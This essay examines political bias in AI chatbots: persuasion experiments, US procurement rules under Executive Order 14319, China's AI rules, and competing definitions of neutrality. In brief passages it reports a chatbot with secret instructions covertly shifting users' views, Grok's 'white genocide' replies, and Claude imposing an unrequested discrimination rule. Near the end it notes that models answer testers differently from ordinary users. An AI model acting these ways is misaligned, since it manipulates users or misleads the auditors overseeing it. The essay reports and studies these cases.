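Warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to talk them out of it truthfully. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some randomly chosen participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured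 the other party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by only 0.86, which is 28 percent less. They also wrote more and argued back more than participants who got no warning.

So Vance and Markey may be reducing the influence they warn about each time they call a chatbot biased. But the warning makes people less likely to be persuaded by good arguments as well as bad ones, and in this experiment, people who were warned kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

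Users may also react to a slant by leaving. In the eight-week experiment, people whose chatbot had secret instructions rated it as slightly more biased and were about 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. They didn't use it noticeably less during the study, but they were being paid.

If people choose chatbots that agree with them, a slanted chatbot will mostly talk to users who already share its views. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) offered participants a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. Most liberals (88.8 percent) and moderates (75.4 percent) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2 percent) chose the right-leaning one. Users may then stay with their chatbot out of habit. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) cites an experiment with four models in which people picked the same model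 again 71 percent of the time, making them about seven times as likely to return to the last model as to switch to any particular one of the others.

If people chose chatbots that share their politics, fewer would change their views, since Science News reports that chatbots had little effect on people who already agreed with them. But if most moderates use a left-leaning chatbot, it will reach the people whose views could shift the most.

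### From small effects to elections

Persuasion experiments assign people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but everyday users may never do so. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Much political use is also practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5 percent of users' political messages in the chat records it examined were for looking up information, writing or handling documents.

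Some people ask chatbots how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for progressive sources and a strategic choice in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. Since she had told Claude her politics and her aim, the advice is weak evidence of its default lean, but an answer like that could affect a vote more directly than a slanted remark about taxes. Many more people may see AI answers without looking for them. In a caucusai survey, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 62 percent said they would use Google to learn about candidates, and Google often places AI summaries above its results.

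Experiments may also underestimate the effect because participants usually talk once with an unfamiliar chatbot, while ordinary users return for months to one they trust. Whether repeated small effects add up depends partly on how quickly each one fades. In the *Nature* experiment, the shifts were weaker but still present a month later. In a side test by Velez and colleagues, participants discussed social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The eight-week experiment found no clear sign of accumulation, but its users encountered the argument only a few times.

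Even a tiny effect could matter in a close race. Suppose 5 million people vote in a state, 13 percent of them consult a chatbot about politics, as in Britain, and the chatbot's lean moves 1 percent of those users from one candidate to the other. That is 6,500 people, and the lead changes by 13,000 because one candidate loses each vote and the other gains it. Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 12,000 votes out of 5 million. The 1 percent is a guess, small enough for the experiments on ordinary chatbots to have missed it, and the true figure could be zero. The calculation also assumes that the chatbots all lean the same way and that nothing else the voters read or hear before election day undoes the change.

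## What governments require, and what political neutrality could mean

It remains unclear whether an ordinary chatbot's lean changes votes, but the federal government already has rules about the politics of the chatbots it buys. They come from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on July 23. The order requires the heads of federal agencies to buy only language models "developed in accordance with" two principles. A company that sells nothing to the government has no duties under the order. Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market.

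He gave three examples of the problem. One model, evidently Google's Gemini, had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other groups. A third wrote that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples concern race or gender. The order contains no evidence about taxes, guns or the minimum wage, the topics on which researchers have since done most of their testing.

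### What the order forbids

The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

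The word "intentionally" excludes unplanned lean, the kind Rozado describes. To prove a breach, an agency would need internal instructions showing intent, and nobody has yet produced any. But an official could rely on the neutrality requirement instead, because it doesn't mention intent.

The exception for judgments that users can find out about is also broad. Trump told his budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents and, where practicable, to avoid requiring the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications. Read literally, the exception would allow an openly partisan chatbot, conservative or progressive, though it would still be hard to call such a chatbot a nonpartisan tool.

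DEI is the only dogma that the order names. Its definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which can conflict with the first principle, truthfulness. Suppose a housing official asks a chatbot why Black families were less likely than white families to own homes in 1960. An accurate answer would describe federal lending rules that excluded many Black families, which is what many historians mean by systemic racism. The model would have to describe this history truthfully while avoiding a concept that the order treats as a distortion.

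### From the order to contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. The Office of Management and Budget issued it on December 11, three weeks late. It repeats both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". It covers nearly every language model that agencies buy, with exceptions for national security systems and models under free open-source licences.

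Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and tests, user guides, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask what the vendor did in pre-training and post-training to affect accuracy, what the system prompt contains, and how the model did on bias tests, such as matched prompts from opposing sides. The guidance therefore covers how the vendor trained the model, but only through the vendor's own account, and it doesn't require officials to examine any training documents.

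Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the guidance leaves vendors to evaluate themselves and handle complaints about their own products. Existing contracts are another gap, because agencies need to amend them only where practicable, or at the latest before extending them. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

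The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then wrote a standard clause and weakened it twice. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma and let the government test models on benchmarks it did not have to disclose. A contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles would also have to pay the reasonable cost of removing its system. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft kept the principles but dropped the reference to DEI, and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems first.

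Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections to the revised GSA AI clause, according to Will (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organisations argued that nobody had explained how to measure "objectivity" or "ideological neutrality", so an administration could fail any model it disliked, and developers might change their models to suit whoever was in office.

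The final version of GSA's AI acquisition policy, which took effect on October 19, 2026, dropped the ban on encoding partisan judgments. It requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They must also report, within seven days, any material change that increases bias. But the government may suspend a model at any time, and may still test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that worries civil liberties lawyers because its meaning is unclear.

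In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the changes reflected how "unworkable" the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor", but with less opportunity than before. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies to chatbots, agents and similar products that handle government data, and a formal rule is still to come.

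Trump's order still tells agencies to require compliance with both principles in every new contract for a language model, but since GSA's retreat, the standard clause spells out little more than the first. An agency that followed the order exactly would probably have to add its own terms.

### Enforcement, and the September accord

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking are "pretty harsh". Hickok, writing in late March 2026, found that the administration had not yet imposed any. A coalition that included her organisation had complained that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" replies and its use of Holocaust deniers' talking points. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people.

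The exemption for national security might cover some of that military use, but it wouldn't cover civilian agencies. xAI could also say that it never intended those replies, which would be a defence against the charge of encoding partisan judgments but not against the charge of being untruthful. The complaint is a good test of the order because it concerns a model whose owner is on the right. If officials penalised only left-leaning models, a rule against partisan AI would itself become partisan, but one complaint without a result doesn't show that they have done so.

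The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, doesn't seem to address ideology. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, outside auditors, and a board committee. The controls are supposed to monitor "alignment", which could in principle include political values, but the dangers Mascellino lists are hacking and biological and chemical threats. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) doesn't mention political bias either. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

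### State discrimination laws as a source of bias

On the day OMB issued its guidance, Trump signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. It singled out a 2024 Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* predicted that states would challenge the order in court.

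Trump's objection is partly right. Suppose a bank's model accurately predicts that 8 percent of applicants in one group and 12 percent in another will fail to repay a loan. If the bank changes the second figure to 8 percent to avoid a lawsuit, the model's output becomes false. But if the 12 percent came from old records that overstate the second group's risk, the same change makes the prediction more accurate. The bank could also leave the predictions alone and change its rule for approving loans.

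The objection is weaker as an explanation for political lean. Colorado's law dealt mainly with decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, and an answer about the minimum wage is not such a decision. Such a law could still have side effects. In the Keeper case, Claude treated ethnicity as a protected trait in a dating service, possibly because it had learned from documents about discrimination law. OMB lets agencies ask vendors about any changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would include those of Colorado, Brussels or Beijing.

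### The constitutional dispute

Senator Markey called the "woke AI" order unconstitutional when Trump issued it. The case against it begins with the First Amendment, which generally stops the government from favouring one viewpoint in private speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media laws in Texas and Florida, the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that choosing and arranging content can be protected expression, and that a state may not interfere with those choices to improve ideological balance. A developer that decides how its chatbot should discuss race arguably makes a similar choice. Trump's order names one ideology as destructive and threatens companies with the loss of contracts. Because the order's terms are vague, companies may also avoid more than it forbids.

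Defenders reply that the government may choose what it buys. When an agency uses a chatbot to write letters or summarise reports, the words become the agency's own. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services on the condition that their staff did not counsel patients about abortion. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it accepted a vague standard of "decency" for arts grants, partly because the government was giving out money rather than punishing anyone.

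The government's power as a buyer has limits, however. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that made organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive money to fight AIDS, because the rule controlled what they said outside the programme the government was funding.

The strength of the defenders' case therefore depends on how a company would have to comply. If it can write a separate system prompt for federal users, the condition affects only the government's version, and their case is strong. If it has to change its pre-training text or preference tuning, keeping two models would be expensive, so it might sell the altered one to everybody. The critics can point out that the order covers how a model was "developed" and that GSA's clause mentions training, but the disclosure option supports the defenders, since it lets a vendor keep its model as it is and publish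 its values.

Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. The companies best placed to challenge the order also want federal contracts, so they have a reason not to sue.

### China's rules

China's government openly regulates the values AI services express and how developers train the models. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or divide the country. Developers must take their training data from lawful sources, work to improve its truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, and write clear rules for the people who label the data. If a service could influence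 public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

A technical standard from 2024 added numerical thresholds. Developers should not use a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the material sampled from it is illegal or harmful, which includes material that violates socialist values. The finished model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones, some of which concern China's political system. To pass, a chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than avoid the subject.

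China's rules are the clearest example of the government-imposed censorship that Vance warned about in Paris. They differ from the American order in two main ways. An American company can turn down federal contracts and keep its model unchanged, while a Chinese company can't legally offer a public chatbot at home without following the rules. China also requires models to follow a particular ideology, whereas the American order requires them to have none. The second difference is less secure because it depends on officials applying the order fairly. Both countries' rules use the words "accuracy" and "objectivity," which do little to restrain an official who can decide what they mean.

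Waight and colleagues found that text from state media can make a model more favourable to Beijing. But the Chinese rules also have limits. They don't cover American tax policy, for example, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro leaned left on American questions in *The Washington Post*'s test. A state can apparently control what a model says on the subjects it cares about, while web text and later training shape the model's other answers.

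### Four definitions on one question

American officials have required neutrality without defining it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the minimum wage, at a time when 60 percent of Americans want an increase and researchers agree that small increases eliminate few jobs but disagree about large ones. The figures and findings in this example are invented. Four common definitions of neutrality would produce different answers to the user's question.

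| Definition | A neutral answer on the minimum wage | What an auditor would need besides the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 150 words for an increase and 150 against | A list of the sides |
| Matching public opinion | Mild support for an increase | A recent survey |
| Equal approval | A description of both views that both sides accept as fair | People from each side |
| Sticking to evidence | The likely effects on pay and jobs, with no verdict | An agreed summary of the research |

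Equal space is the easiest to apply, but the result depends on how you count the sides. If the sides are "raise it" and "don't raise it", supporters of raising it get half the answer. If they are "raise it", "leave it alone" and "abolish it", those supporters get a third, although nobody's opinion has changed. A developer could also fill one side's 150 words with weak arguments. On a question of fact, equal space misleads. An answer that gave 150 words to the claim that vaccines cause autism would suggest a dispute among scientists that doesn't exist.

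Neutrality could mean matching public opinion, which avoids giving a tiny minority half the answer. Santurkar and colleagues measured something like this when they compared models with Americans' survey responses. But a chatbot that matches public opinion repeats whatever most people think. A chatbot matched to American opinion in 1958 would have opposed marriage between Black and white people. It also has to match a particular public, and Danes and Texans disagree about wages. By this definition, a chatbot that favoured both a higher minimum wage and the death penalty could be neutral in the United States, where most people support the death penalty. Anyone who tested it on only one of those subjects would still report a lean.

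The Center for Human-Compatible AI uses equal approval as its standard, which means choosing the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides can reach together. The center based this standard on Wikipedia's policy of describing disputes so that the main participants agree the text presents their views accurately.

The proposal also calls for equal percentages, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose 62 percent of each side approve of one answer on the minimum wage, while 85 percent of supporters and 63 percent of opponents approve of another. Strict equality would mean choosing the first, although the second has more approval on both sides. The second seems the more sensible choice, because neither side gains from an answer it considers less fair.

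For very bitter disputes, approval may be low whatever the chatbot writes. For example, the center thinks the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20 percent of each side. Someone also has to decide which groups count, and the center expects researchers could consult only three to five. An activist might plant text online to make a fringe position look popular enough to include.

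Sticking to evidence is close to the order's first principle. It works well for the part of the question about jobs, but evidence can't determine how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. The center adds that an answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Hickok goes further and argues that language models have no way to determine what is factual. That is too strong for current models, which can look up sources and check calculations, but they still have to decide which findings to put first.

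### Where the definitions conflict

An answer can't satisfy all four definitions at once. Under equal space, supporters of an increase get half the answer, while under public opinion, the answer would side with them or give them at least 60 percent of the space. Equal approval and evidence conflict when one side believes something false. Imagine that many opponents think any increase, however small, causes mass unemployment. If the chatbot corrects them, 30 percent of opponents might call its answer fair. If it presents their belief without comment, 55 percent might, and the less accurate answer would count as more neutral under equal approval.

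The Center for Human-Compatible AI accepts part of this downside. It would have a chatbot give a user who believes the earth is flat the best arguments for that view, hoping the user will find the arguments for a round earth more convincing. A chatbot could similarly state the opponents' belief about wages in their own terms, then report what the studies found. That would probably satisfy fewer opponents than silence would, but it would treat them with respect without misleading anyone else.

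This approach depends on a chatbot that can change people's minds. The center explains why neutrality can't mean having no influence at all, as some people would define it. A developer could repeat experiments like the one on Biden and Trump, adjusting the model each time until conversations no longer shifted anyone's vote. That model would resist every change of mind, including well-founded ones. If a user who opposed any increase began to find the evidence on small increases persuasive, the model would have to argue back, hide the studies or lie. So a shift in users' opinions does not by itself prove bias, which depends on whether the chatbot persuaded them with good arguments or by leaving things out.

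For the minimum wage, the most defensible approach is probably to judge answers about its effects on pay and jobs by the evidence, and answers about what Congress should do by equal approval. A developer would still have to decide where to draw the line between the two kinds of question, and partisans will dispute that decision.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor can test all four definitions without seeing the training data, because they all concern a model's answers. Equal space takes almost no effort to check, but it is also the easiest to fake. Checking whether answers match public opinion requires only a good survey. Equal approval requires a panel of people to rate every new set of answers, unless researchers train a model to predict their ratings, as developers already do with reward models. Checking answers against the evidence is easy where experts agree, but professional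 fact-checkers often disagree about political posts.

The order's ban on "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments is much harder to check, because an auditor would need the developer's rating instructions and internal messages. OMB does not explicitly ask vendors for either in its guidance.

GSA's first draft allowed the government to keep its own tests secret. Secrecy helps because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass the test without changing how it answers anything else. But a company that fails a secret test can't show that the questions were unfair, and the *Post*'s test shows how much a few questions and a word limit can affect the results. The government could publish its scoring rules and a sample of questions and keep the rest private.

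An audit would also have to vary who seems to be asking. Models tend to respond to an unidentified questioner as they would to a researcher, so an auditor who gave no identity could approve a chatbot that responds quite differently to ordinary users.
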